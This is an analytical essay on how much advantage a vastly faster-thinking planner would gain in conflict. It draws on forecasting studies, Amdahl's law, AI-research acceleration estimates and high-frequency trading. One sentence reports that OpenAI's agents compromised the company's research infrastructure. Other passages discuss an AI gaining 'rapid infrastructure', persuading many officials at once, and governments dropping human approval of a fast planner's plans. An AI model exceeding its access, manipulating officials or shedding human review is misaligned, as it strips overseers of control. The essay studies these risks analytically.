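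*FutureSim* (Goel, Chandak and colleagues, 2026) found signs that extra thinking eventually stops improving forecasts. AI agents received news articles day by day and forecast 330 real events from early 2026, without a list of possible answers. The best agent, GPT 5.5, ended with the right answer as its top choice 25 percent of the time. Across five effort settings, its forecasts improved up to "high" and then levelled off. Some agents also began treating their own earlier notes as established facts, which made them overconfident. A mind that spends years thinking about one crisis could easily make the same mistake.

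Surveys of people who build forecasting bots give mixed evidence on whether more model calls improve forecasts. *AI Forecasting in 2026* reports that prize-winning bots in autumn 2025 called a language model about 28 times per question, compared with 7 for the rest. *What AI Forecasting Strategy Works Best?* reports that in spring 2026, the number of calls and the money spent per question were only weakly linked to a bot's score. Bots built mainly for research did slightly better than those built mainly for reasoning. With about 40 bots, none of these spring results was statistically significant, and better-funded teams may have had other advantages.

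Access to information seems to matter more. In one live test that *AI Forecasting in 2026* cites, removing web search made a forecaster's Brier score, a measure of error in its probabilities, 3.6 times worse.

### Planning without a forecast

A planner can sometimes choose well without knowing what will happen. Suppose an opponent has three equally likely responses. A plan tailored to one of them is worth 100 if the opponent chooses that response and nothing otherwise, while a more flexible plan is worth 60 whatever happens. The tailored plan is worth about 33 on average, so the planner should choose the flexible one unless it can raise its confidence in one response above 60 percent. The flexible plan provides 60 without a forecast, and a perfect forecast would add 40.

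Relief agencies already plan this way. Palmer explains that forecasters run a weather model about 50 times from slightly different starting points to estimate the chance of a disaster. The agencies choose a threshold in advance, and send food and medicine when the chance passes it. Some of the supplies will be unnecessary, but the agencies no longer have to wait until they are certain.

Pinball players have another way around the limits of prediction. Heninger acknowledges that professionals catch the ball with the flippers and send it up a ramp that returns it to them, so it seldom enters the chaotic part of the table. He regards this technique as working within a limit on skill. Commenters replied that the technique undermines his argument, because players who can't predict 12 bounces can still score almost without limit. One cited a claim that professionals can keep a ball in play for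 days.

Frequent corrections can also keep errors small. If a camera locates Heninger's ball to within a tenth of a millimetre, the error will exceed 2 centimetres within four bounces. If a machine could measure the ball again and nudge it after every bounce, the error would never grow beyond about half a millimetre. One commenter argued that fast control, good prediction and powerful intervention can each substitute for the others, and gave the example of a fusion reactor, where simple but very fast controls contain a chaotic plasma. This is one of the better arguments for speed, although it requires equipment that can act as fast as the mind can think.

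*Chaos Alone Is No Bar to Superintelligence* adds that the argument from chaos would also rule out successful human planning, yet people make plans that work in the same chaotic world. The important question is how many useful regularities people have yet to find, and nobody knows the answer.

A planner in a conflict can reduce the need for prediction by removing the opponent's options. After closing a port, the planner has less need to know when the ships would have sailed. But the opponent may prefer a situation that nobody can predict. Some pinball ramps release extra balls after a player has used them a few times, and Heninger suspects that designers do this to bring back the chaos that a skilled player has learned to avoid. A side that expects to lose an orderly contest against a faster mind has the same reason to create confusion, for example by letting local commanders act on their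 own or by choosing targets at random.

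## What must a fast mind wait for?

Measuring often and correcting small errors is one of the best ways around the limits of prediction, but it works only if a planner's instruments and equipment can keep up with its thinking, and in a conflict most of them can't. Ships sail and factories build at the same pace however fast the planner thinks, so the more a campaign depends on them, the less a speedup shortens it.

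### Amdahl's law

Computer designers ran into this problem in the 1960s. Gene Amdahl, who worked at IBM, pointed out in 1967 that extra processors speed up only the part of a program that they can share, and that the rest soon takes up most of the running time. Amdahl's law applies the same reasoning to any job in which one part gets faster and another doesn't:

overall speedup = 1 ÷ ((1 − p) + p/s)

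Suppose a government's campaign takes 100 days, with 90 spent thinking and 10 spent moving forces. A mind 10,000 times faster does the thinking in 13 minutes, but moving the forces still takes 10 days. The whole campaign is therefore only about ten times faster.

| Share of the project that is thinking | Overall speedup at 10 times | At 100 times | At 10,000 times | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
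| 90% | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 | 10 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 50 | 99 | 100 |
| 99.9% | 9.9 | 91 | 909 | 1,000 |

If half of a project is thinking, a mind only ten times faster than a person gets most of the time savings that faster thinking can provide. Amdahl's law, which describes this limit, also explains why generating tokens faster in Cerebras's test of office tasks shortened the whole job by much less than it shortened token generation.

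The formula assumes that thinking and waiting happen one after the other, but military staffs often do both at once. If a staff plans a landing during the ten days its fleet takes to cross an ocean, planning causes no delay, so a faster planner might produce a better plan but not an earlier landing. The formula also assumes that the planner keeps the original method. A planner with plenty of time to think can look for a method that involves less waiting, and much of the disagreement about fast minds is about how often it would find one.

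### How long the waits are in subjective time

This table converts some ordinary waits into subjective time. A speedup of 50 is the top of the range estimated earlier for the fastest service in late 2026.

| Wait | Calendar time | At 50 times | At 10,000 times | At 1,000,000 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signal to a distant computer and back | 0.1 seconds | 5 seconds | 17 minutes | 28 hours |
| A person's answer in conversation | 10 seconds | 8 minutes | 28 hours | 4 months |
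| One orbit of a low spy satellite | 90 minutes | 3 days | 1.7 years | 170 years |
| Overnight experiment | 12 hours | 25 days | 14 years | 1,400 years |
| Voyage of 5,000 nautical miles at 20 knots | 10 days | 1.4 years | 285 years | 28,500 years |
| Factory order | 3 months | 12 years | 2,500 years | 250,000 years |

A machine could work on something else during these waits, or pause itself to save computing. Waiting delays work the most when each step depends on the result of the one before. Suppose a job on a distant computer has 10,000 such steps. Each step requires ten seconds of thought from a person, and the network takes a tenth of a second to respond. The person needs 28 hours. A mind 10,000 times faster needs 17 minutes, nearly all of it spent waiting for the network. A mind a million times faster than the person would save only another ten seconds.

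The planner could do better by moving its program closer to the computer it is working on. If that cut the network's response time to a thousandth of a second, the mind running at 10,000 times human speed would finish in 20 seconds. High-frequency traders pay for this kind of closeness. Light travels through optical fibre at about 200,000 kilometres a second, so a signal to a computer 6,000 kilometres away takes at least 60 milliseconds to go there and back.

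### Reacting faster than things can change

Hanson argues that a mind managing a physical system should react about as fast as the system's shortest natural period, the time it takes to swing back and forth once. The small moving parts of a human body have periods of a fraction of a second, and human reaction times are similar. Faster reactions would sometimes help, but Hanson thinks they would cost too much. He expects emulations with smaller bodies to want faster minds, because smaller limbs swing faster.

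A rolling ship shows why the benefit runs out. Suppose it rolls once every ten seconds, and has fins strong enough to cancel the roll completely if they respond at once. If they respond late, some of the roll remains:

share of the roll remaining = 2 × sin(π × delay ÷ period)

| Delay | Roll remaining |
|---|---|
| 1 second | 62% |
| 0.25 seconds, about a human reaction time | 16% |
| 0.01 seconds | 0.6% |
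| 0.0001 seconds | 0.006% |

Cutting the delay from a quarter of a second to a hundredth of a second removes another 15 percent of the original roll. Making the controller a hundred times faster again removes only about half a percent more. Similarly, if an enemy division needs two days to change direction, a commander who responds within a minute has little advantage over one who responds within an hour. Against an incoming missile, that same difference could determine whether the missile is stopped.

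Hanson's argument is about how soon to react, so it doesn't show that thinking for longer is useless. If the division can't turn for two days, a planner could spend that time improving its plan. Hanson expected speed to help in negotiations, where a faster mind can out-think the other side, and in races between rival projects, though he noted that something other than thinking may determine how long a project takes.

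### Could a fast mind find faster tools?

Some readers objected to Critch's comparison of people with plants and rocks. One argued that processing information ten million times faster doesn't make a mind ten million times more capable, since it may still have to act through physical processes that take ordinary amounts of time. The reader gave the example of a military drone that needs a human operator's permission to fire. An AI controlling the drone could fire without waiting for permission, but the drone wouldn't fly any faster. Moving it 100 times as fast would take at least 10,000 times the energy, because kinetic energy rises with the square of speed.

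Another reader replied with a thought experiment in which one side in a war or business rivalry gets only four days a year. That side would surely do badly, even with a perfectly secure room for its discussions. But the example slows that side's actions as well as its thinking, and the objection is that a fast mind might have an advantage only in thinking.

A better reply, from Yudkowsky's 2008 chapter, is that a fast mind wouldn't settle for slow tools. He expected it to combine whatever abilities it had to first get "rapid infrastructure", a way to act on the world on a large scale in very little time. He chose molecular nanotechnology as his example because its basic operations are fast and it could copy itself using atoms, which are available everywhere.

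If he is right, the mind has to wait a long time only once. Suppose a campaign requires 100 days of physical work, and the mind can spend seven days building tools that work 1,000 times faster. It finishes in 7.1 days, including the time to build the tools. If the tools would take a year to build, it should start the campaign with the slow tools it already has.

The number of rounds of testing therefore matters. If a new tool needs 50 day-long laboratory tests, and each depends on the last, testing takes 50 days however fast the designer thinks. Careful design could reduce the number of tests or let the laboratory run many at once. But Yudkowsky's scenario takes about a week, which leaves time for very few rounds, so nearly everything would have to work the first time. Nobody has built nanotechnology of this kind, so there is no record of how many attempts it would take.

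A fast mind could also hire people. One of Critch's readers imagined an AI that earns money by doing many jobs online and then sends employees wherever it needs someone in person. This would solve the problem of not having a body, but the employees would work at human speed.

### How much has AI sped up AI research?

AI companies have some of the best evidence of what happens when part of a job gets much faster. The models of early 2026 already wrote far faster than people, and programmers used them all day. In *My picture of the present in AI* (2026), Greenblatt estimated that by April, AI tools helped engineers at OpenAI and Anthropic as much as working 1.6 times faster would, up from 1.4 at the start of the year. He estimated an even smaller speedup for AI progress as a whole, 1.15 to 1.2 times.

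Greenblatt gave several reasons for the difference. Engineering is only part of AI research, which also needs computing power for experiments. Better algorithms account for perhaps 60 to 80 percent of AI progress, and larger training runs and more data account for the rest. AI can cut the human time for some tasks by a factor of three to ten, but people have moved towards tasks where it helps most, including less valuable ones, so they tend to overestimate the benefit. These figures are Greenblatt's best guesses, not measurements.

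Under Amdahl's law, if engineering made up about 35 to 44 percent of the work behind AI progress, making engineering 1.6 times faster would make overall progress 1.15 to 1.2 times faster. Even infinitely fast engineering would make it only 1.5 to 1.8 times faster. Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, makes a similar point about programming. If half of a team's time goes on work other than coding, and each piece of code needs that work, faster coding can at most double the team's output. One commenter on his analysis said AI let their team test more product ideas at lower cost, but the team found good ones about as often as before.

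These limits hold only while AI does not do the other work, and it has been doing more of it. OpenAI published two reports on this in the autumn of 2026. The first, *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (September 2026), reported that OpenAI's research organisation used AI agents for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labour. Researchers were running more experiments than ever, though they also had more computing power. OpenAI expected overall progress to lag behind such figures, because the tasks hardest to automate would take up more of researchers' time. More than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention.

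By October the average was 5.7 agent workdays per researcher per day, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), which summarises OpenAI's November report. Agents completed 46 percent of tasks that would take a person two to four hours without help, up from 23 percent in March, and 35 percent of four-to-eight-hour tasks, up from 13 percent. Part of the rise may come from researchers learning which tasks to give them. Results also vary widely by task. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that agents failed 75 percent of complex coding tasks for inference, the running of finished models. Even with 79 percent of checks automated, a researcher still has to wait for whoever fixes that code.

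Hours of agent work don't show how much faster research is going. METR's staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic trying to measure this. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* estimates that Anthropic's scores on a combined set of benchmarks were rising 1.9 times as fast as before October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that other ways of analysing the data gave between 1.1 and 2.9 times, and that including other developers' models gave 1.4. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80 percent of the acceleration.

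Anthropic gave a similar public estimate in August, saying that AI made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2" (quoted in Brinsa, 2026, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*).

| Estimate | What got faster | Speedup |
|---|---|---|
| Greenblatt, start of 2026 | Engineering at leading AI companies | 1.4 |
| Greenblatt, April 2026 | Engineering at leading AI companies | 1.6 |
| Greenblatt, April 2026 | AI progress as a whole | 1.15 to 1.2 |
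| Anthropic, August 2026 | Anthropic's research | Under 2 |
| METR, November 2026 | Anthropic's benchmark progress, from all causes | 1.9 |

The estimates measure different things, so the rise down the table isn't a trend. METR's figure covers tasks with clear answers, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. All the figures are far below the 20- to 50-fold speed advantage that a leading model on the fastest service has over a person on a single task. But they may not be near a ceiling, since METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, as Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*.

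Most sciences probably involve more waiting than AI research does. *Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026) studied how 1,819 academic scientists used ChatGPT and found that reading and writing made up over half of the average scientist's scientific messages. A biologist who reads papers ten times faster still has to wait for cells to grow.

### Waiting for organisations

Much of the waiting in a large project is for other people to decide, agree or change how they work. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect such delays to determine how quickly AI affects society more than the models' abilities do. In medicine, for example, AI may well find drugs sooner, but clinical trials take years because of regulations and safety risks. They criticise people who point this out without going on to ask how to shorten the trials, for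 example by doing some of the testing on computers.

Moderna's COVID-19 vaccine illustrates both points. The company settled on the design in January 2020, about two days after Chinese scientists published the virus's genetic sequence. American regulators authorised the vaccine eleven months later, after trials, and factories were already making it by then. An instant design would have saved about two days. But a vaccine normally takes years to reach authorisation, so governments and companies were able to shorten testing and manufacturing once they had a strong enough reason.

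War also gives a government a strong reason to change its rules, and the wait for permission is one of the easiest to remove. The government can let its fast planner act without waiting for officials to read and approve each proposal. If its opponent does the same, officials who insist on reading everything may seem to be putting their own side at risk, even though they would be the people most likely to notice a bad plan.

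Organisations can choose to wait even when speed matters to them. In July 2026, OpenAI discovered that its agents had compromised its research infrastructure, and it paused one kind of training on its newest models for two weeks. In August it put further restrictions on its Astra models. Computing for that kind of work on Astra fell by 59 percent in a week, but researchers offset about 85 percent of the drop by using more for other models. A planner that can't proceed with one part of a campaign could also switch to another.

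### Where is the wait short?

Software and mathematics have the shortest waits. A computer can often test a code change in seconds, and proof-checking software needs no laboratory. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds that the recent acceleration in AI is concentrated in programming and mathematics. It notes that developers have targeted both fields and that computers can easily check the answers, so progress elsewhere may have been slower. Kapoor and colleagues describe a growing gap between AI's results on such tasks and on open-ended ones. When they had agents attempt open-ended AI research, expert reviewers clearly rejected the resulting papers.

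Attacks on computer networks can take hours instead of weeks. GPT-6.2 Astra, for example, broke into a simulated company network in a median of about 15 hours. A real network also has defenders, who can disconnect machines or restore them from backups.

Persuasion is harder to classify, because a fast mind can't make one person think any faster but can talk to many people at once. Suppose it runs at 10,000 times human speed and gives each reply a full minute of thought. Each reply then takes six milliseconds, so in the ten seconds one person needs to answer, it could reply to about 1,700 others. If it failed to convince one official, it could try the next. A thousand slower machines could hold as many conversations, but they would put less thought into each reply if they answered as quickly. Even so, people often take days to change their minds, and an official who has changed theirs may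 still need a committee's approval.

A planner's goal determines how much of a conflict it could move into these areas. Suppose a government wants to stop an invasion with a campaign that would take 40 days of thinking and 60 days of moving ships and supplies. Fast thinking alone cuts the campaign from 100 days to 60. If the planner can also replace half of the physical work with a one-day attack on the enemy's supply computers, the campaign takes 31 days, 30 of which are spent moving the remaining ships and supplies. The effects of the computer attack may also wear off within days, while a fleet can stay in place for months.

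The planner may need no ships to steal a secret or discredit a politician, but it can't hold a city or feed an army the same way. The opponent can also move its own activities out of the planner's reach, as Van Riper did in Millennium Challenge by sending his orders by motorcycle. This slows the opponent down, so even threatening an attack could help the planner.

The planner can also have some of the slow physical work done before a crisis begins. A government that has already moved its ships and stocked its warehouses can use a good idea as soon as its planner has one. If the ships are still in port when a 24-hour ultimatum arrives, and the voyage takes ten days, they can't get there in time. A planner that thinks 10,000 times faster than a human would then have the equivalent of 240,000 hours to find a plan that doesn't need them.

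## What has raw speed earned high-frequency traders?

Financial markets have hardly any of these waits. Once a trader decides to buy, an exchange's computers can complete the purchase in well under a thousandth of a second. High-frequency trading firms use computers to buy and sell shares, currencies and other assets at about this pace. Many compete to react first, so they come closer than any other business to the contest of tempo Boyd described.

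High-frequency traders are also far faster than people. *Quantifying the high-frequency trading “arms race”* (Aquilina, Budish and O’Neill, 2021) found that in London in 2015 the quickest firms could respond to a message from the exchange in about 29 microseconds (millionths of a second). A human reaction takes about a quarter of a second, nearly 9,000 times as long. For this one simple task, traders already have roughly the speedup of the fast planner, and their profits show how much it has been worth.

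### One trade, step by step

Latency is the delay between a signal and a response. In latency arbitrage, a trader profits by reaching an out-of-date price before anyone else. The standard example uses two investments that track the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. One is a futures contract, traded in Chicago, which is an agreement to buy or sell at a set price on a later date. The other is a fund, traded in New York, that owns the companies' shares. The two prices should move together, but news of a change takes a few thousandths of a second to travel between the cities.

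Suppose a market maker, a firm that makes money by always offering both to buy and to sell, has 1,000 shares of the fund for sale at $500.00 each.

1. A large purchase in Chicago pushes up the futures price. The fund's shares are now worth $500.05, but the offer in New York still stands at $500.00.
2. Several trading firms see the new price in Chicago and send it to their computers in New York.
3. The market maker's computer tries to cancel the old offer, while the other firms' computers try to buy the shares.
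4. The exchange deals with these messages one at a time, in the order it receives them. If a purchase comes first, the buyer makes about $50. If the cancellation comes first, nobody gets the shares.
5. The exchange tells everyone else that they were too late.

The traders in this race all have the same information, and none of them has to work out anything difficult. Even if all their messages arrived at almost the same instant, the exchange would still have to put one of them first. Market makers recover their losses by slightly widening the gap between their buying and selling prices, so other investors pay for the races.

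### The race between Chicago and New York

Budish, Cramton and Shim (2015), in *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race*, followed this pair of investments from 2005 to 2011. The median duration of an opportunity fell from 97 milliseconds in 2005 to 7 in 2011 because traders were taking the out-of-date offers sooner. The profit per opportunity hardly changed. The researchers estimated that the trade was worth about $75 million a year. A firm would have had to become 14 times faster over those six years just to keep up with the market, and a firm that kept its old equipment would have stopped winning these trades.

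Firms spent heavily to keep up. In 2010 Spread Networks finished a nearly straight fibre-optic cable between the two cities, at an estimated cost of $300 million. It cut a message's round-trip time from 16 milliseconds to 13. Within a few years, chains of microwave towers had cut it to about 8.1 milliseconds, since radio waves travel faster through air than light does through glass. Light travelling in a straight line would need about 7.9 milliseconds, so there was almost nothing left to gain on that route. Firms kept competing to reduce the remaining delays by building their trading programs into hardware and renting space beside exchanges, or even on their roofs.

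A simple example shows why trading firms keep paying for more speed. Suppose two equally fast firms evenly split opportunities worth $100 million a year. If one spends $20 million a year on a faster link, it wins every race and keeps $80 million instead of $50 million. The other firm now earns nothing, so it buys the same link. Each firm then wins half the races again but keeps only $30 million a year, $20 million less than before either bought the link.

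Budish and his colleagues blame the way exchanges work. They propose that an exchange collect orders for, say, a tenth of a second and then fill them all at a single price. A firm that is 10 microseconds faster than its rival would then benefit only when news came just before the cut-off, about one time in 10,000. Otherwise, the two firms would have to compete on price. Rival governments could in principle do something similar, for example by agreeing to wait a day before responding to an incident at sea, but they would have no exchange to enforce the agreement.

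### What happens in a race

Ordinary market records show completed trades but not failed attempts, so researchers can't use them to tell whether anyone was racing. Aquilina and colleagues used data that Britain's financial regulator had obtained through its legal powers. It contained every message between traders and the London Stock Exchange about 350 large companies over 43 days in 2015, including the notices sent to traders whose attempts came too late. There were about 2.2 billion messages in total.

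The researchers counted a race when at least two traders went for the same price, at least one succeeded and at least one failed. The second trader also had to act too soon to be responding to the first, which usually meant within about 200 microseconds. They found:

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Races per day in the shares of each of the 100 largest companies | 537, or about one a minute |
| Most common winning margin | 5 to 10 microseconds |
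| Average value of a race | about £2 |
| Share of trading in the 100 largest companies that took place in races | 22% |
| Races won by the six most successful firms | 82% |
| Total value per year in the UK | about £60 million |
| Total value per year in the world's stock markets | about $5 billion |

Chance alone doesn't explain how often these races occurred. If traders had sent their messages at random times, two would have come close enough together to count as a race only about four times a day for each large company.

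The six leading firms also lost most of the races. The most successful one won 21 percent of them and was the first loser in another 18 percent. The margins were so small that in about 4 percent of races, tiny random delays inside the exchange's computers kept the first message to arrive from winning. In about a fifth of races, the winner had a loss, judged by the price a second later.

The races for a typical large company's shares lasted a total of 0.043 seconds a day. More than a fifth of the day's trading happened in that time, but the profits came to about 42 pence for every £10,000 of shares traded. That is too little for most households to notice. It matters more to large investors, whose trading costs would fall by an estimated 17 percent if the races stopped. The worldwide figure is the least certain result, since Aquilina and colleagues extrapolated it from one exchange over nine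 weeks. Other reasonable ways of defining a race gave totals from $2.3 billion to $8.4 billion.

### Is it enough to be fast?

The London data show that fast firms win races, but not how much a firm gains by moving up the ranking. Baron, Brogaard and colleagues (2017), in *Risk and Return in High-Frequency Trading*, studied this with five years of records from Sweden. They compared 16 high-frequency firms trading 25 large Swedish companies between 2010 and 2014, and ranked the firms each month by their quickest reactions. After allowing for differences in how the firms traded, they estimated these average revenues:

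| Rank by speed | Revenue per day, in kronor | In dollars |
|---|---|---|
| Fastest firm | 51,000 | 6,500 |
| Second to fifth | 26,300 | 3,400 |
| All others | 10,900 | 1,400 |

A firm's reaction time in microseconds predicted little about its revenue beyond what its speed rank already predicted. The fastest firm's reaction time fell from about 62 microseconds in 2010 to about 10 in 2014, so a firm that reacted in 62 microseconds in 2014 would no longer have been the fastest.

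Competition also shrank the fastest firm's lead. In 2010 the top five firms as a group took more than 1,280 microseconds, about 20 times as long as the fastest. By 2014 they had almost caught up. Revenue nevertheless remained concentrated in a few firms, and the fastest firm still earned the most. New entrants tended to be slower, earn less and leave.

The fastest firms earned no more per krona traded than the others, but they earned more in total because they made more trades. Baron and colleagues concluded that these firms reached more of the opportunities but were no better at judging new information.

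A well-run firm might be both fast and good at trading, in which case speed wouldn't be the cause of its success. To check, the researchers compared firms' revenues before and after the Stockholm exchange offered faster connections in 2011 and again in 2012. Three firms moved up the speed ranking and four moved down, and revenues improved more for those that moved up. Seven firms are too few to settle the question, but the result agrees with the rest of the data.

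### How a tiny edge becomes a steady profit

The best-known evidence of what fast trading can earn is a filing by Virtu, an American high-frequency firm preparing to go public. Virtu Financial's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2014) reported one losing day in 1,278 trading days, from January 2009 to February 2014. Yet 49.6 percent of the roughly 3.2 million trades Virtu made each day in early 2014 earned no profit.

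The two figures are consistent. If every trade won or lost one dollar, independently of the others, and 50.4 percent of trades won, the average gain would be 0.8 cents a trade. A firm making 1,000 such trades a day would lose money on about 39 percent of days. A firm making 3.2 million a day would earn $25,600 on an average day, with a standard deviation of about $1,800, and would practically never have a losing day.

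Real trades differ in size, and many can lose money at once when a whole market moves. Virtu reduced this risk by hedging, which means balancing each purchase with the sale of something similar so that a general rise or fall has little effect. It also spread its trading over many countries and kinds of asset. Its record therefore owes a good deal to caution as well as speed. Virtu also had a strong reason to publicize that record, because it was trying to sell its shares.

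This way of making money needs an enormous number of attempts. Raising the chance of success by 0.4 percentage points would make no visible difference over ten crises, which is more than most leaders face. A fast planner would need a much larger advantage in each crisis to come close to Virtu's consistency.

### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

On 1 August 2012, Knight Capital, a firm that handled about a tenth of American share trading, lost more than $460 million in 45 minutes. The SEC, the US markets regulator, explained how in its order *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013).

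Knight stopped using one of its trading functions in 2003 but left the code on its computers. In 2005 it moved the part that counted how many shares the function had already bought or sold, and never tested the function again. In July 2012 a technician installed new software on seven of eight servers and missed the last one. The new software reused an old switch, which still turned on the abandoned function on the eighth server. When the market opened, that server kept sending orders to buy and sell shares for customer orders it had already filled. It made 4 million trades, about 1,500 a second, while trying to fill 212 customer orders.

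Knight's computers had sent staff 97 emails mentioning the error before trading began, but nobody acted on them. Once the losses started, staff tried to fix the problem by removing the new software from the seven servers that were working properly, which spread the fault to them. The loss nearly bankrupted Knight, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Knight Capital’s massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine* (2013), and the company merged with a rival the following summer.

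The SEC warned that without proper controls, speed can "turn an otherwise manageable error into an extreme event". A person placing the same orders by telephone would have noticed the mistake after a handful of trades. Knight's machines were fast only at acting, and the people supervising them thought at normal speed. The first warning email came 89 minutes before the market opened. If someone had asked it to look, a mind 10,000 times faster than a person would have had about 20 months to read the email and find the missing software.

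A much simpler safeguard, an automatic stop, might also have worked. Knight's main monitoring tool relied on a person to notice the problem, whereas Virtu Financial's computers freeze any trading strategy whose revenue goes outside preset limits, even if it is making unexpectedly large profits. Virtu acknowledged that these freezes could cost it money when markets were most volatile. A military version would have a more serious drawback, because it could leave a country undefended during a real attack.

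### Have rivals competed the profits away?

TABB Group, a research firm, estimated that high-frequency firms' revenue from trading American shares fell from about $7.2 billion in 2009 to less than $1 billion in 2017. Competition caused only part of the decline. Markets were unusually turbulent during the financial crisis, which gave fast traders more price changes to exploit, and they became much calmer afterwards.

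TABB's later figure is hard to reconcile with the estimate of $5 billion a year for latency arbitrage worldwide, since the United States has by far the largest stock market. The two estimates use different methods, and neither is based on a full set of company accounts. The available accounts suggest that firms have not spent all their winnings on the race for speed. Baron and his colleagues found from public filings that five large high-frequency firms kept between 27 and 65 percent of their trading revenue as profit.

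Virtu was very profitable for its size, with net income of $182 million in 2013 and only 151 employees, but it was still small by the standards of finance. Latency arbitrage is hard to expand because a winner can buy only what is on offer at the old price. In the earlier example, a firm with $10 billion would get the same 1,000 shares and make the same $50 as a firm with $1 million. A firm therefore can't use its winnings to make the next race worth more.

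The largest trading firms now earn much more than Virtu did. Jane Street took in about $20.5 billion from trading in 2024, and Citadel Securities about $9.7 billion. Both firms are fast, but they also price complicated assets, risk large amounts of their own money and sometimes hold investments for days or longer. Their success partly reflects good judgement and plenty of capital, and outsiders can't tell how much comes from speed.

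### How far does the comparison with conflict go?

There is strong evidence from trading that a small lead in reaction time can be worth having even when everyone is already extremely fast. A government's missile or network defences might benefit similarly against an opponent of nearly equal speed. The evidence also suggests that such a lead is expensive to keep, since rivals can buy the same equipment.

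High-frequency traders' earnings from raw speed have little bearing on the value of thinking for longer, because even a mind running 10,000 times faster than a person would experience a 10-microsecond margin as only a tenth of a second. Trading firms think hard about what their programs should do, but at human speed, over weeks and months beforehand.

The firms in these races were also close to equal. A planner with a speedup of 10,000 might face an opponent with none, so a better comparison for that case is between the fastest traders and everyone else. In London, the six leading firms did about 80 percent of the buying and selling at out-of-date prices but had made only 42 percent of the offers that racers took, so much of their profit came from slower participants. Those participants lost steadily but not by much, and a pension fund that holds its shares for ten years hardly needs to care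 who is faster. Slower participants could also protect themselves by offering less generous prices or trading less often, while a country under attack can't choose to take part less often.

Exchanges also limit what the winner of a race can do. The winner isn't allowed to break into the loser's computers or cut its cables. The loser misses a profit of a few pounds and can enter the next race a minute later on the same terms. In a war, the side that acts first may destroy the radar or communications that the other side needs to respond, and a single win of that kind could affect everything that follows. Evidence from markets may therefore understate the value of speed where a first blow can disable an opponent, though it probably overstates that value where the target is an army that needs two days to turn round.

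Traders can also trust the signal they react to, because a new price in Chicago is a fact that everyone can see. A radar track or a burst of strange network traffic, however, may be a false alarm. A program that responded to such warnings in 29 microseconds would respond just as fast to the false ones, so a government would have good reason to use some of the time its speed saves to check them first.
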